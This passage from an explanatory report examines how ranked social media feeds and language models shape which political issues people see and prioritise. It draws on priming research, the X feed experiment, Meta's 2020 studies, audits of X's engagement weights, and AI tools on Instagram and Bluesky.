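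When an issue gets more attention, the party that voters trust more on it does not always benefit. Mentions of immigration jumped among both parties' supporters in early 2026, but for opposite reasons. A curator who only counted immigration stories could not have told which party they would help.

### How many votes?

The size of the effect on votes is easiest to judge from Bartels's *Priming and Persuasion in Presidential Campaigns*, which uses interviews with 6,926 major-party voters from the six American presidential elections between 1980 and 2000. To deal with the objection Lenz first raised in a 2004 paper, Bartels estimated how strongly voters' views at the start of the fall campaign predicted both their voting intentions at the time and the votes they reported after the election. Voters could not have picked up those early views from the campaign that followed, so if the views predicted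 the final vote better than they had predicted the earlier intention, they had probably come to matter more to voters' choices.

| What voters considered | Increase in weight during the campaign | Average effect on the incumbent party's vote share, in either direction |
|---|---|---|
| Party loyalty | 17% | 0.4 points |
| Policy issues | 107% | 0.5 points |
| The candidates' personal qualities | 26% | 0.7 points |
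| The economy | 17% (not statistically significant) | 0.9 points |

The weight voters gave to policy issues doubled, but more than half of that increase came from the 1988 election. Without 1988, the increase was a little under 40%. Even a doubling changed few votes, because opinion on the issues was fairly evenly divided and the extra weight helped both sides. In 1980, by contrast, voters were very gloomy about the economy, with an average score of −0.63 on a scale from −1 to 1. The economy's growing weight that fall reduced Carter's support by an estimated 3.3 points, the largest priming effect in the study, though he would have lost anyway.

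Changes in voters' opinions of the candidates mattered more than priming, moving the vote by about 2 points on average. Bartels concluded that priming was mostly "a matter of academic interest to political psychologists" and rarely a major factor in who won.

These estimates cover two months in which both parties spent heavily to promote their own issues, so their efforts may have largely canceled out. If a ranking program promoted one party's issues to millions of users for years, the other party might have no equally powerful way to respond. In an experiment on X, the feed shifted users' policy priorities. But the effect on support would still be modest. In Bryanov's experiment with Google News headlines, the share of people naming an issue was about 6 percentage points higher when they had seen headlines about it. With the 20-point difference in support from the example above, that increase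 would add little more than 1 point to Party A's support, and only if everyone who named the issue also based their vote on it.

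## What have experiments and audits of social media feeds found?

Researchers chose what people saw in most agenda-setting experiments, but social media companies control their own feeds and can change the ranking at any time without telling anyone. Researchers have studied these live feeds in two ways. Some pay users to switch between a platform's ranked feed and its chronological feed and then survey them, which can reveal effects on what people think. Others run **audits**, in which they examine a system's outputs to find what it favors. An audit alone doesn't measure what users think important.

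### Seven weeks on X

In 2023, X users could choose between a chronological feed ("Following") and an algorithmic one ("For you"), which added posts from accounts they did not follow, moved some posts up and left others out. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) used this choice to run a randomized experiment without the company's cooperation. They asked people to rank policy areas by priority, so their study is directly relevant to the public agenda.

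The polling company YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month. After a first survey that July, the researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it. About seven weeks later, 4,965 people completed a second survey.

The algorithmic feed was X's default, and 76% of participants were already using it, so the random assignment produced two experiments. The first covered the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed, and compared those who switched to the algorithmic feed with those who stayed. The second covered the 3,759 who started on the algorithmic feed, and compared those who switched to the chronological feed with those who stayed. The table shows the effect of each switch in percentage points, with 95% intervals for the first experiment.

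| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 (0.7 to 8.7) | +0.9 |
| Considers the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 (0.8 to 10.2) | −1.0 |
| Has no positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 (1.8 to 13.0) | −0.8 |
| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 (0.7 to 9.7) | −1.6 |
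| Follows conservative accounts | +3.7 (0.5 to 7.0) | +0.2 |

None of the differences in the last column is statistically significant.

The issues in the first row include inflation, immigration and crime. Each person's score seems to be the fraction of their top three priorities that were Republican ones, since the typical scores Gauthier and colleagues report are zero, one third, two thirds and one. The average score was 37.8% on the chronological feed and 42.5% on the algorithmic feed, a difference of 4.7 points. If this interpretation of the score is right, the algorithm changed about one priority for every seven people, and the 4.7 points are not the share of people who changed their minds. On the researchers' broader measure of conservative priorities, the effect was 0.11 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the sample to about the 54th percentile.

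The estimate is imprecise because only a quarter of the sample started on the chronological feed. The true effect could be close to zero or almost twice the estimate. Testing several outcomes also makes a fluke more likely. To guard against this, the researchers combined all the questions about policies and current events into one index. The index rose by 0.12 standard deviations (0.04 to 0.21). If the algorithm had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur about four times in a thousand.

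In the second survey, 85% of participants said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time. Among those who let the researchers record their feed, 89% were on the right one. The main estimates group people by assigned feed, whether or not they used it, which keeps the groups comparable but tends to dilute any effect. Estimates for the people who complied were very similar. People who had to switch feeds were slightly more likely to drop out (22.7% versus 20.9%), but the researchers' checks suggest that this did not produce the results.

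Switching the algorithm on did not change which party people identified with or their affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own party and toward the other one. Both estimated effects were close to zero and precise.

Too little data alone does not explain why the experiment found no effect from switching the algorithm off. A rough calculation from the reported figures gives a 95% interval of about −1.2 to 3.1 points for the effect on Republican priorities. If switching the algorithm off reversed the effect of switching it on, the change should have been around −4.7 points, well outside that range.

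### The accounts people kept following

Gauthier and colleagues think the explanation is whom people follow. Several hundred participants installed a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts they would see under each setting. The researchers then used the language model Llama 3 to label each post's political leaning and type of account.

| Share of posts | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
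|---|---|---|
| From news outlets | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |

Participants saw about twice as many liberal as conservative posts on both feeds, which is unsurprising because 46% of them were Democrats and 21% were Republicans. But the algorithm increased the conservative share of posts by more than the liberal share. It also cut posts from news outlets by more than half.

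After seven weeks, people the researchers had switched to the algorithmic feed were more likely to follow conservative accounts, especially those of activists. They were no more likely to follow liberal accounts or news outlets. A followed account keeps appearing in the chronological feed. These people's chronological feeds would have shown 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched.

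Suppose a woman who has always used the chronological feed tries the algorithmic one. It shows her posts by an activist who writes about border crossings every day, and she follows him. When she switches back, she still sees his posts. Someone who has used the algorithmic feed for years has already followed accounts like his, so turning it off removes much less of its influence than one might expect.

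The follow data fit this account but don't prove it. The researchers randomly assigned the feeds, but participants chose which accounts to follow, and only 556 of the people who started on the chronological feed shared their account names. Another possible explanation is that people who turn off a default differ from people who leave it on in ways that make them react differently to the same posts. Chronological users were older, more educated and more likely to use X for news. Gauthier and colleagues found that differences like these did not explain the results, but they acknowledge that personality might.

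X has since replaced the ranking system that these participants used, so the size and direction of the effect may differ today. Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, argued in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) that the algorithm promoted highly engaging political content, which happened to be more conservative in that setting. In his view, the same kind of ranking could favor other political positions in another country. Gauthier and colleagues, by contrast, note that the effects may depend on what a platform's owner wants.

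### Was this agenda-setting?

The experiment shows that a ranking system changed which issues people said should come first, but not that they saw more posts about those issues. The researchers labeled posts as liberal or conservative and did not report how much of each feed was about immigration, inflation or crime. Without those figures, nobody can link an increase in posts about an issue to an increase in how important people think it is.

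At least two processes could have produced the result. The algorithm may have shown people more about crime and immigration, making those issues come to mind more easily, as in the standard account of agenda-setting. Or conservative users may have learned from activists which issues their side cared about and adopted those priorities, as voters in Lenz's research adopted their preferred party's positions. The effects seemed to occur mostly among Republicans and independents, which gives the second explanation some support, but the sample was too small to test reliably whether these groups differed from Democrats.

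The feed changed people's opinions as well as their priorities. They ranked immigration higher, and their views on Trump and Ukraine shifted by roughly as much. A feed that changes whose posts people see, as well as which issues, can be expected to affect both. The effect on attitudes was larger than Anand, King and colleagues found when they changed single news stories, perhaps because seven weeks of posts from people one has chosen to follow are more persuasive than an article.

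The effect could also reach people who don't use X, by changing what the media cover. Belén Laspra, a philosopher at the University of Oviedo, told Science Media Centre Spain that many journalists and politicians use X and carry its topics into newspapers and parliaments. The experiment compared individual users, so it could not detect this wider effect.

### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

An earlier and better-known experiment found no significant effect on attitudes. During the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, worked with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, to move consenting users from the default ranked feeds to chronological ones. These users spent substantially less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook they also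 saw less uncivil language and more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. After three months, there was no significant change in their political knowledge, polarization or other key attitudes.

Switching the algorithm off had no effect on attitudes in either study, and both studies also found no effect on affective polarization. The results on X that differ come from switching the algorithm on, which Guess and colleagues did not do in the Meta experiment. If people keep following the accounts that an algorithm has introduced them to, removing the algorithm will change little, so finding no effect from removing it is weak evidence that it never had one.

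Experiments in which people leave a platform fit this explanation, because leaving removes both the accounts they follow and the ranking. Gauthier and colleagues cite research in which people who deactivated Facebook in 2018 became less polarized. A similar experiment in 2020 suggested that deactivation reduced support for Trump, but the result did not meet the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

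The difference may have other causes. Facebook in 2020 and X in 2023 had different owners and different mixes of posts. During the Meta experiment, the company made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's news feed, so the group that stayed on the algorithm did not see its usual version. The experiment's main outcomes were also polarization and knowledge, which may be harder to change than how people rank issues. Still, other experiments have changed affective polarization by deliberately re-ranking posts.

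Both experiments also leave out a slower effect, which could change the public agenda substantially. Moving a few thousand people to another feed does not change what everyone else posts. Over several years, though, politicians and journalists may learn which subjects the algorithm promotes and write more about them. Milli and colleagues make this point about the Meta study, and it also applies to the one on X.

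The Meta project also produced evidence on whether people with separately ranked feeds can still share one public agenda. UT Austin's *First findings shed light on role of social media algorithms* (2023), a summary of the project by one of the universities involved, reports that many political news links on Facebook reached mainly conservatives or mainly liberals. The two groups could still share an agenda if they read about the same issues, such as the border, in articles that framed them differently. Researchers would have to sort the links by issue to find out whether the groups' agendas differ.

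A platform can also show less public affairs content overall. Facebook has ranked posts by friends and family above those by media organizations since 2018, and in 2021 it further reduced how often it showed civic content. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) attributes a drop in news visibility to such changes. In the 2023 data from X, the algorithm also gave news outlets less than half the space they had in the chronological feed. A resident whose feed contains little news may not hear about the fire station, even if the ranking treats every issue alike.

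### What audits of Twitter and X found

Twitter introduced its ranked feed in 2016, six years before Elon Musk bought the company. An audit from before the purchase, by Huszár and colleagues (2022), found that the algorithm already amplified right-leaning political content, showing it more than a chronological feed would have. *Liberals and conservatives share information differently on social media* reports that, in the United States, the algorithm amplified posts by Republican members of Congress more than posts by Democratic members. The tilt in the 2023 data is therefore less likely to have been entirely Musk's doing. The audit does not show which issues gained exposure, because legislators from the same party post about many subjects.

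In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) asked whether engagement ranking gives people what they want. They compared posts from Twitter's ranked timeline with posts from a chronological one and surveyed users about individual posts. The ranked timeline contained more posts that were emotionally charged or hostile to the other political side. After reading posts the algorithm picked, users tended to feel better about their own side and worse about the other. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), which reviews audits of X, describes the amplified posts as divisive content that users say they do not want.

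That audit comes closer to measuring an effect on people than a count of posts does. But it recorded how users felt just after reading posts, and anger at the other party may fade within hours. Milli and colleagues say it is unclear whether ranking has lasting effects on attitudes. They also did not ask which issues people thought important, although a system that favors angry posts will presumably favor issues that make people angry. A dispute over a new homeless shelter is more likely to rank high than one over how the city values its pension fund, even if the pension dispute involves more money.

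### The cost of arguing

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), a newer audit, suggests how a feed can come to differ from what its users care about. In September and October 2024, the researchers recruited 715 American users of X, who filled in a survey on 19 basic values, such as tradition, security and care for nature, and installed an extension that recorded their "For you" and "Following" feeds. An AI model then labelled the values each post expressed. For each user, the researchers could then compare the values the person held with those that were more common in the "For you" feed than in the "Following" feed.

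Posts from followed accounts mostly matched what users said they valued, but the algorithm's choices tended to conflict with those values. It amplified posts about upholding tradition, following rules and keeping society safe, and demoted posts about looking after people, being dependable or protecting nature, as the researchers explain in an article republished by Stuff.

Values overlap with issues. A post about a burglary is likely to express concern for safety, and one about a polluted river is likely to express concern for nature. The algorithm may therefore have made crime more prominent and the environment less so, which would fit the shift toward Republican priorities that Gauthier and colleagues measured a year earlier. This is a guess until someone counts the posts on each issue.

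The researchers attribute this to people arguing in replies. Users mostly liked and reposted things they agreed with, but their replies matched their values less well, and Democrats' replies on average went slightly against their values. *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (Gault, 2026) reports that replies made up only 6.8% of interactions. However, X's algorithm gives a reply much more weight than a like. The burglary post in the earlier example overtook the one about the school budget for the same reason, once a reply was worth ten likes. X's system also learns from replies, so a user who writes an angry answer to a post about immigration is then shown more posts of the kind that made them angry.

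*How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* (2026), Stanford's announcement of the study, says users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. This overstates the findings, because likes were far more common than replies and mostly went to posts that users agreed with. If the researchers are right, the problem comes from the weights the company chose.

The loop remains a hypothesis. According to Petrova (2026), in *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values*, the study was observational, and the researchers tracked users' likes and replies for 24 hours after collecting their feeds. Those replies came too late to have shaped the feeds in the study, though they may resemble the same users' earlier replies. Popularity could also explain the mismatch, which was more than four times as large for Democrats as for Republicans. The most popular posts across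 the platform tended to express values closer to those of Republicans, so an algorithm that promotes popular posts would show Democrats posts that conflict with their values even if they never replied to anything. Epstein told Gault that he would need more research to explain the difference between the parties.

X may already have changed its algorithm in response. Nikita Bier, the company's former head of product, said recommendations of this kind of content had since fallen by an order of magnitude, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *斯坦福大学研究* (2026). X had not formally responded to the study when the report appeared.

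### What a place at the top is worth

The audits of X mostly compare which posts appear, but position also matters because people pay more attention to the top of a list. In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025) measured how much more attention the top posts get on Reddit's "popular" page, which collects trending posts from across the site. They took screenshots of ten posts and rotated the order, so that the same post appeared first for some people and seventh for others. Each of the 585 American participants picked one to three posts they would like to read from each of three screenshots.

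Moving a post from first place to somewhere between sixth and tenth cut its odds of being picked by about 40%. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a post with a 25% chance of being picked in first place would have about a 17% chance lower down. Participants seemed mostly unaware that position affected their choices. When asked how they had chosen, 94% mentioned the content of the posts and only 4.6% mentioned position.

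A post's position made no significant difference to how relevant, trustworthy or well made people judged it to be. This fits Bryanov's result for reordered headlines. In both experiments, people saw the whole list at once, so the loss of attention is probably greater in a feed they have to scroll through.

The result is a reason to measure an issue's salience in a feed by more than the number of posts. A better measure is its **exposure share**, the fraction of the feed's total attention that goes to that issue, with higher positions counting for more. Suppose a page has ten posts, two of them about crime. As a simplification, let each of the top five posts count as 1 and each of the bottom five as 0.6, for a total of 8. Crime's exposure share is 2 ÷ 8, or 25%, if both crime posts are in the top five, and 1.2 ÷ 8, or 15%, if both are in the bottom five. A simple count would give 20% in both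 cases.

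## Where do language models already choose what people see?

Companies describe many feeds as powered by AI, but the models in them do different jobs. Some models read posts and judge them. Others share only the architecture of a language model and are trained to predict clicks and likes.

| Job | What the model produces | Example | Users of the whole service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting engagement | The chance that a user will like, answer or report a post | Phoenix, on X | 600 million a month (2025) |
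| Labeling | A topic or warning label for another program to use | Grox, on X; topic names on Instagram | 3 billion a month on Instagram (2025) |
| Ranking on instruction | A feed that fits a written request | Attie, for Bluesky | Invitation only at launch (March 2026) |
| Writing an answer | A short text that mentions a few stories or issues | Google's AI Overviews | More than 2 billion a month (2025) |

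The last column overstates how many people the models reach with news. The figure for X comes from the company, which does not publish how many of those people ever open its ranked feed, as Social Media Today points out. Many Google searches have nothing to do with public affairs.

### What "ranked by Grok" means

In October 2025, Elon Musk announced that Grok, a language model made by his company xAI, would soon run X's recommendations. He said Grok would "literally read every post" and watch every video, more than 100 million a day, and that X would delete all its hand-written ranking rules within four to six weeks. X later began using AI to sort the "Following" feed too. According to Social Media Today, Musk described the feed's posts as "ranked by Grok", while X said AI sorted them by "predicted engagement and relevance to you". Users can still switch to chronological order.

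X's wording is closer to what its published code does. The ranking model, Phoenix, is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. X adapted its code from an early version of Grok. xAI trained Grok to predict the next word of a text, but X trained Phoenix to predict what a user will do with a post. Phoenix does not follow written instructions and cannot explain its choices. This **engagement-trained transformer** does the same job as older engagement rankers, using a newer kind of network.

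The change was still a big one for X's engineers. The earlier system relied on hundreds of hand-designed features, according to helloai's *x just open sourced its algorithm*. Phoenix instead learns from each user's history of likes, replies and shares.

### From a few thousand posts to 35

In the notes to its May code release, X (2026) explains how the "For you" feed works. When a user opens the feed, one program collects recent posts from accounts the user follows. A second program, Phoenix, then searches for posts by strangers. It represents the user's history as a list of numbers and each post as another list, multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The posts with the highest totals become candidates for the feed. A post about the fire station by someone the user doesn't follow is therefore unlikely to become a candidate unless it resembles posts the user has reacted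 to.

The system first removes duplicates, old posts, and posts that are by blocked authors or contain muted keywords. Phoenix then predicts how likely the user is to take various actions on each remaining post. These include liking it, replying to it, reposting it and following its author, as well as marking it "not interested", reporting it, and muting or blocking its author. The system combines these predictions in a weighted sum, like the one for likes and replies but with many more actions.

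Actions that signal dislike have negative weights. X first published the weights it uses on August 13, 2026, as Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times as much as a like"). X has changed some of them since.

| Predicted action | Weight, August 2026 | Weight, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Reply to an original post, when author and user follow each other | 20 | 20 |
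| Copy the link | 20 | 20 |
| Mark "not interested" | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Report | −234 | −234 |

Most of the August figures come from *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post that walks through the code. The December figures, and the August weight for "not interested", come from *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by Mick, an X user who follows each release. Both writers used AI to read the code rather than working from an explanation by X, so small errors are possible.

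An ordinary reply had a weight of 5 in August, ten times that of a like, which is the same ratio as in the earlier example. That example compared a school budget post (9% chance of a like, 1% of a reply) with a burglary post (5% and 4%). With the August weights, the budget post scores 0.095 and the burglary post 0.225. But if Phoenix also predicts a 0.5% chance that the user will mark the burglary post "not interested", that post loses 0.216 points and drops to 0.009, below the budget post.

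X's weights apply to predictions of what one user will do, not to counts of what other people have done. Some users divided the size of the report weight, 234, by the like weight, 0.5, and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X gives reports a large weight partly because they are rare, and their tiny predicted probability would otherwise hardly affect the score.

### What happens to an issue after scoring

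Phoenix scores each post independently of the other candidates. This keeps scores consistent and lets X reuse them for a few minutes, but it also prevents Phoenix from detecting when nine of the ten highest-scoring posts are about the same burglary. Any limit on how much of the feed one issue takes up has to come from later steps.

One of these steps reduces the scores of repeated posts by the same author. The first post keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5% and the third about 44%, and no post keeps less than 25%. This stops one activist from filling the feed with posts about border crossings, but it doesn't lower the scores when ten activists each post about them once.

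Another step compares the candidates and penalizes those that are too similar. Its effect on the public agenda depends on what the software counts as similar. Two reports of the same burglary probably count, but stories about a burglary, a trial and police pay may not, even though a resident would see all three as crime news.

Posts by accounts the user doesn't follow also lose a quarter of their score, as do replies and reposts by accounts the user follows. Original posts by followed accounts don't receive this penalty, so following an activist helps that activist's posts in the ranked feed as well as in the chronological one. This fits the explanation Gauthier and colleagues gave for the results of their experiment on X, although X used a different ranking system at the time.

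The system then picks 50 posts and shows up to 35. The extra posts replace any that fail a final check, which is much stricter for accounts the user doesn't follow, with 26 additional tests. One rule, which X added because of Brazilian electoral law, removes certain posts about Brazil's 2026 elections from recommendations but treats posts by followed accounts differently. X clearly still uses hand-written rules like these, although Musk promised to delete them all, and some directly affect which political posts people see.

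### A language model that labels posts

X's May release added a separate service called Grox, which sorts posts into categories, detects spam and checks posts against X's policies. Musk's claim that Grok would read every post fits this service better than it fits Phoenix. But labeling a post is different from ranking it, and a label has an effect only if another part of the system uses it.

In the December release, X's system now looks up labels from its Grok spam check for the top 200 candidate posts while it builds a feed. These labels can mark a post as pushing people to reply, share or click. X says predicted replies no longer count toward the rank of a post with the reply label. Mick could not confirm that the change is live, because the last switch is missing from the public code, but thinks it probably is.

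Such a label could greatly lower a post's score. With the August weights, the burglary post gets 0.2 of its 0.225 points from predicted replies. If Grok labelled it as reply bait, its score would fall to 0.025, well below the budget post's. A post that ends with "Should the council close the fire station? Tell us below" might lose points in the same way, even though the question is fair. A language model's judgment would then determine which posts count as bait and which as invitations to debate.

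The label may do less about the problem Epstein and colleagues found, that users who reply angrily seem to get more of the posts that anger them. A plain report about a homeless shelter can start a furious argument even if its writer doesn't ask for replies. X has also built, but not switched on, a 70% cut for strangers' posts that get more than seven reposts per 100 likes or far more link clicks than usual. X calls this "negativity", but people also repost breaking news and click through to articles, so the cut could hide news as well as outrage.

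### Predicting how long people will read

In October 2026, Musk said X was developing models that would better predict how long users look at a post and which posts they read to the end. *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* (Tom's Guide) presented this as a move away from relying mainly on likes, reposts and replies. *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reported that X had not explained how it would introduce the models or how much weight it would give them relative to existing signals.

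The formula already included viewing time. The August code gave each predicted second a weight of 0.004, so 30 seconds would add 0.12 points, more than the budget post earned from likes and replies together. Better predictions of viewing time could therefore change the order of a feed a good deal, even if X kept the same weights.

The change could help issues that need explaining, because people may spend two minutes reading a clear account of the school budget without liking or replying to it. It could equally help a gripping description of the burglary. Phoenix would still be predicting what users do rather than whether a post is worth their time.

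### Topic names on Instagram

Instagram uses language models to tell users what its ranking system has inferred about them. Its Your Algorithm control shows users an AI-generated summary of the topics that influence their recommendations and lets them ask for more or less of each. Since June 10, 2026, the control has covered the main feed, short videos and the Explore page, and a change in one place applies to all three, according to Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm*. Social Media Today reports that Instagram began testing the control on short videos in October 2025.

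Particle.news' *Instagram Lets Users Edit Topics That Shape Their Main Feed* describes how Instagram uses language models to analyze clusters of content and write a readable name for each. A separate recommendation system still does the ranking, and it uses people's topic choices to adjust what it shows them.

How a language model groups and names the topics in a feed can greatly affect what people can filter out. Suppose a resident is tired of reading about burglaries. If the model lists "crime" as a topic, she can turn it down and keep the rest of her local news. But if it groups burglaries with school budgets and the fire station under "local news", turning that topic down hides all three. Unless she can add a better topic herself, she can only turn down the ones on the list.

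Social Media Today expects most users to keep scrolling and leave feed controls alone, though this is opinion rather than measurement. Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, wants people to be able to choose "moods, vibes, or content types" as well as topics, according to EMARKETER's *Instagram’s Your Algorithm gives users more feed control, raising stakes for advertisers*. Requests for moods or vibes would be hard to fit into a list of topics and would be closer to written instructions.

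### Feeds built from a written request

Bluesky, a social network similar to X, lets people subscribe to feeds that other users have designed, but designing one used to require programming. In March 2026 Jay Graber, who had stepped down as Bluesky's chief executive to work on the project, introduced Attie, an app that builds a feed from a description in ordinary language. According to The Next Web's *Bluesky’s new Attie app uses AI to give you full control* (2026), Attie runs on Claude, Anthropic's language model, and opened by invitation only, with a waiting list. Engadget's *Bluesky's next product is an AI assistant* reports that one example on Attie's website begins by asking for electronic music and experimental sound.

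Graber says that users describe the posts they want and "the coding agent builds the feed", according to heise online's *Bluesky introduces AI assistant "Attie" for custom social feeds*. A coding agent is a language model that writes and runs programs. It could build the feed in at least two ways, which would affect the public agenda differently.

Suppose a resident asks for posts that will help her vote in the council election. The agent might write an ordinary program that selects posts containing words such as "council" and "ballot". The language model would then be involved only in interpreting the request, and the program would miss a post about the fire station that never mentions the council. Or the agent might set up a feed in which a language model reads each new post and judges whether it would help her. That feed could include the fire station post, but it would cost more to run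 and its choices would be harder to predict. Graber's description fits both designs, but only the second is language-model ranking in the full sense.

X has promised something similar on a far larger scale. In his October 2025 announcement, Musk said users would be able to adjust their feeds, temporarily or permanently, by asking Grok. In its notes to the May 2026 release, X mentions topics that users follow, but no step that passes a written request to Phoenix. X could add such a step without replacing Phoenix. For example, Grok could turn "less crime, more about schools" into topic settings, and Phoenix would still rank posts by predicted engagement within those settings.

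Language-model ranking therefore seems to reach far fewer people than the other jobs, at least among these systems. Large feeds mostly use models to predict engagement or label posts, so a written instruction about which issues to show would not directly affect Phoenix.

### Answers and digests

A model that writes answers controls what people see more tightly than a feed does. A typical system searches for relevant pages, passes some of their text to a language model, and has the model write a few paragraphs with links. An issue can be missing from the answer because the search missed it or because the model left it out. A user who keeps scrolling through X may reach a story in thirtieth place, but an answer that names four issues doesn't show the user a fifth unless they ask again.

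Answers written by language models have a large potential audience. Google said its AI Overviews, which appear above ordinary search results, had more than 2 billion monthly users by July 2025. OpenAI said in October 2025 that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users. Neither figure measures how many people were looking for news, or how many took an answer as a guide to what matters.

Google's AI Overviews falsely linked two Munich publishers to scams and subscription traps, apparently by confusing them with other companies, and made connections that none of the linked sources contained. The Regional Court of Munich issued a temporary injunction and held that an overview is Google's own content and not just a list of search results, according to Techdirt's *algorithm*, a page that collects the blog's stories about algorithms.

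That reasoning also applies to agenda-setting. A list of links leaves some of the selection to the reader, whereas an overview presents a finished selection in Google's words. But the Munich publishers could point to false statements about themselves, while an accurate overview of a city's problems that leaves out the fire station may contain no false statement to challenge.

### What the platforms disclose

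X publishes more about its ranking than its main competitors do. YouTube, TikTok, Instagram and Facebook keep their ranking systems proprietary and offer limited public documentation, and Google has not released the code that ranks its search results, according to PPC Land (2026). Instagram's topic summary shows users part of what the system has inferred about them, but they can't check how much each topic counts.

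X's record on transparency is uneven. Its January 2026 release included the formula but no weights, trained model or training data, although Musk had promised all the code behind recommendations. In May, X added a trained but very small version of Phoenix, with two layers, that outsiders can run. In July, Musk promised to publish X's entire codebase. Hutchinson (2026) noted in *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase* that Musk's earlier offers of transparency had fallen short. The August release included working weights and went considerably further than the earlier releases.

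Some smaller projects disclose more. MySky, a Bluesky feed, has a settings panel that shows the whole ranking process exactly as it runs, according to AT Protocol's *MySky* (2026), by Jonathan Stray.

Even complete code would not show which issues the feed favors, which is the main question about the public agenda. Anyone can now look up how much a predicted reply counts toward a post's ranking on X, but not whether Phoenix predicts more replies to posts about crime than to posts about schools. Those predictions depend on what the full model has learned from users' behavior, so researchers still have to record real feeds and sort the posts by issue.

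## How does ranking by a language model differ from ranking by predicted engagement?

An engagement ranker puts posts about crime at the top of a feed if it predicts that users will react to them, while a language model does so if it rates them as the best fit for its instructions. The two can put the same posts in very different orders, and an operator who dislikes the order would change it differently for each ranker.

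| | Engagement ranking | Language-model ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Source of priorities | Users' past behavior and the company's weights | Training text, later training by the developer, and a written instruction |
| What it can see | Histories of likes and replies, popularity, who follows whom | The text of the posts, plus anything the operator adds |
| New issues | Little data to go on at first | Can judge the first post, if another system selects it |
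| Response to events | Has to wait for users to react | Needs no reactions, but may lack recent knowledge |
| How to change it | New weights or new training | A new sentence |

### Where the priorities come from

LinkedIn ranks its feed by predicted engagement. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that uses up to 1,000 posts a member has recently seen, and what the member did with each, to predict whether the member will linger on a new post, like it, comment on it or share it. The ranking depends on members' behavior and on the company's choice of which behavior counts, but nobody specifies which issues matter.

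A language model's priorities come partly from its training text, which teaches it what subjects people treat as serious. Developers then train it further to be helpful and safe, which may make it more or less likely to promote violent or divisive posts. The operator's instruction also affects the ranking, but "Rank these posts by public importance" doesn't define importance, so the model has to rely mostly on its training. It may have learned the habits of newspaper editors from their articles, but that is a guess.

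Some systems combine the two methods. *Large Scale Retrieval for the LinkedIn Feed using Causal Language Models* (2025) describes how LinkedIn has trained a language model on engagement data to find candidate posts. A model trained this way can process a post's text and still favor posts that members tend to click on.

### What each ranker can see

LinkedIn tried using a language model to rank its feed. Engineers wrote out what they knew about a post and a member as text, ending with a question such as "Will the member click on this post?", and trained the model to answer yes or no. In live tests, it never beat the existing ranker. Hertel and colleagues report that the model did well on posts from outside a member's network, but that text conveyed poorly how close two members were. The model also made poor use of numbers such as like counts. The experiment tested how well a language model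 predicts clicks, so it gives little evidence about how well one would judge an issue's importance.

Popular accounts still have an advantage when a language model ranks posts by their text alone. In *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2026) had three language models repeatedly choose ten out of a hundred posts from X. When the models saw only the text, the authors they chose had about 57,000 followers on average, compared with 6,300 for those they passed over. When the models also saw each post's likes and retweets, the average for chosen authors rose to about 116,000. A few huge accounts pull these averages up, but popular people evidently write posts that models pick even without seeing a follower count.

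Unlike X's ranker, a language model can compare posts with one another, because an operator can give it the whole list at once. It could therefore avoid filling the top places with posts about one burglary, but it may not. In *Diagnosing LLM Reranker Behavior Under Fixed Evidence Pools* (2026), a GPT model's top three choices repeated one another more than those of a simple word-matching method, while a Llama model's were about as varied as that method's.

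### How new issues get in

Suppose a laboratory finds a toxic chemical in a city's tap water, and users of the local news app have never discussed the subject. An engagement ranker has no past reactions to the subject to learn from. *PinEqualizer* (2026), which describes how Pinterest tries to correct this problem, reports that models that rely on past engagement tend to underestimate fresh content and overestimate old content.

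A language model can judge the first post about the water from its text. *LLM-Derived Priors for Thompson Sampling in Cold-Start Comment Recommendation* (2026) tested how much this helps when the goal is clicks. The system started with a language model's estimate of each comment's appeal and updated it as users clicked or didn't. The estimates helped most while data on behavior was scarce, with comments that had been shown 10 to 49 times. For comments shown more than 200 times, the version that used estimates based on their content got about 4% fewer clicks than a version without such estimates.

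But an app that selects candidates by past engagement may drop the first post about the water before the language model can rank it. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Retrieval Bottlenecks in LLM-Based Cold-Start Recommendation* (2026) reports tests in which standard methods included the right item among their top 200 candidates only 4.6% to 22.9% of the time. They often missed the item because it was new and nobody had interacted with it. The figures for news may differ.

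### How fast they respond to events

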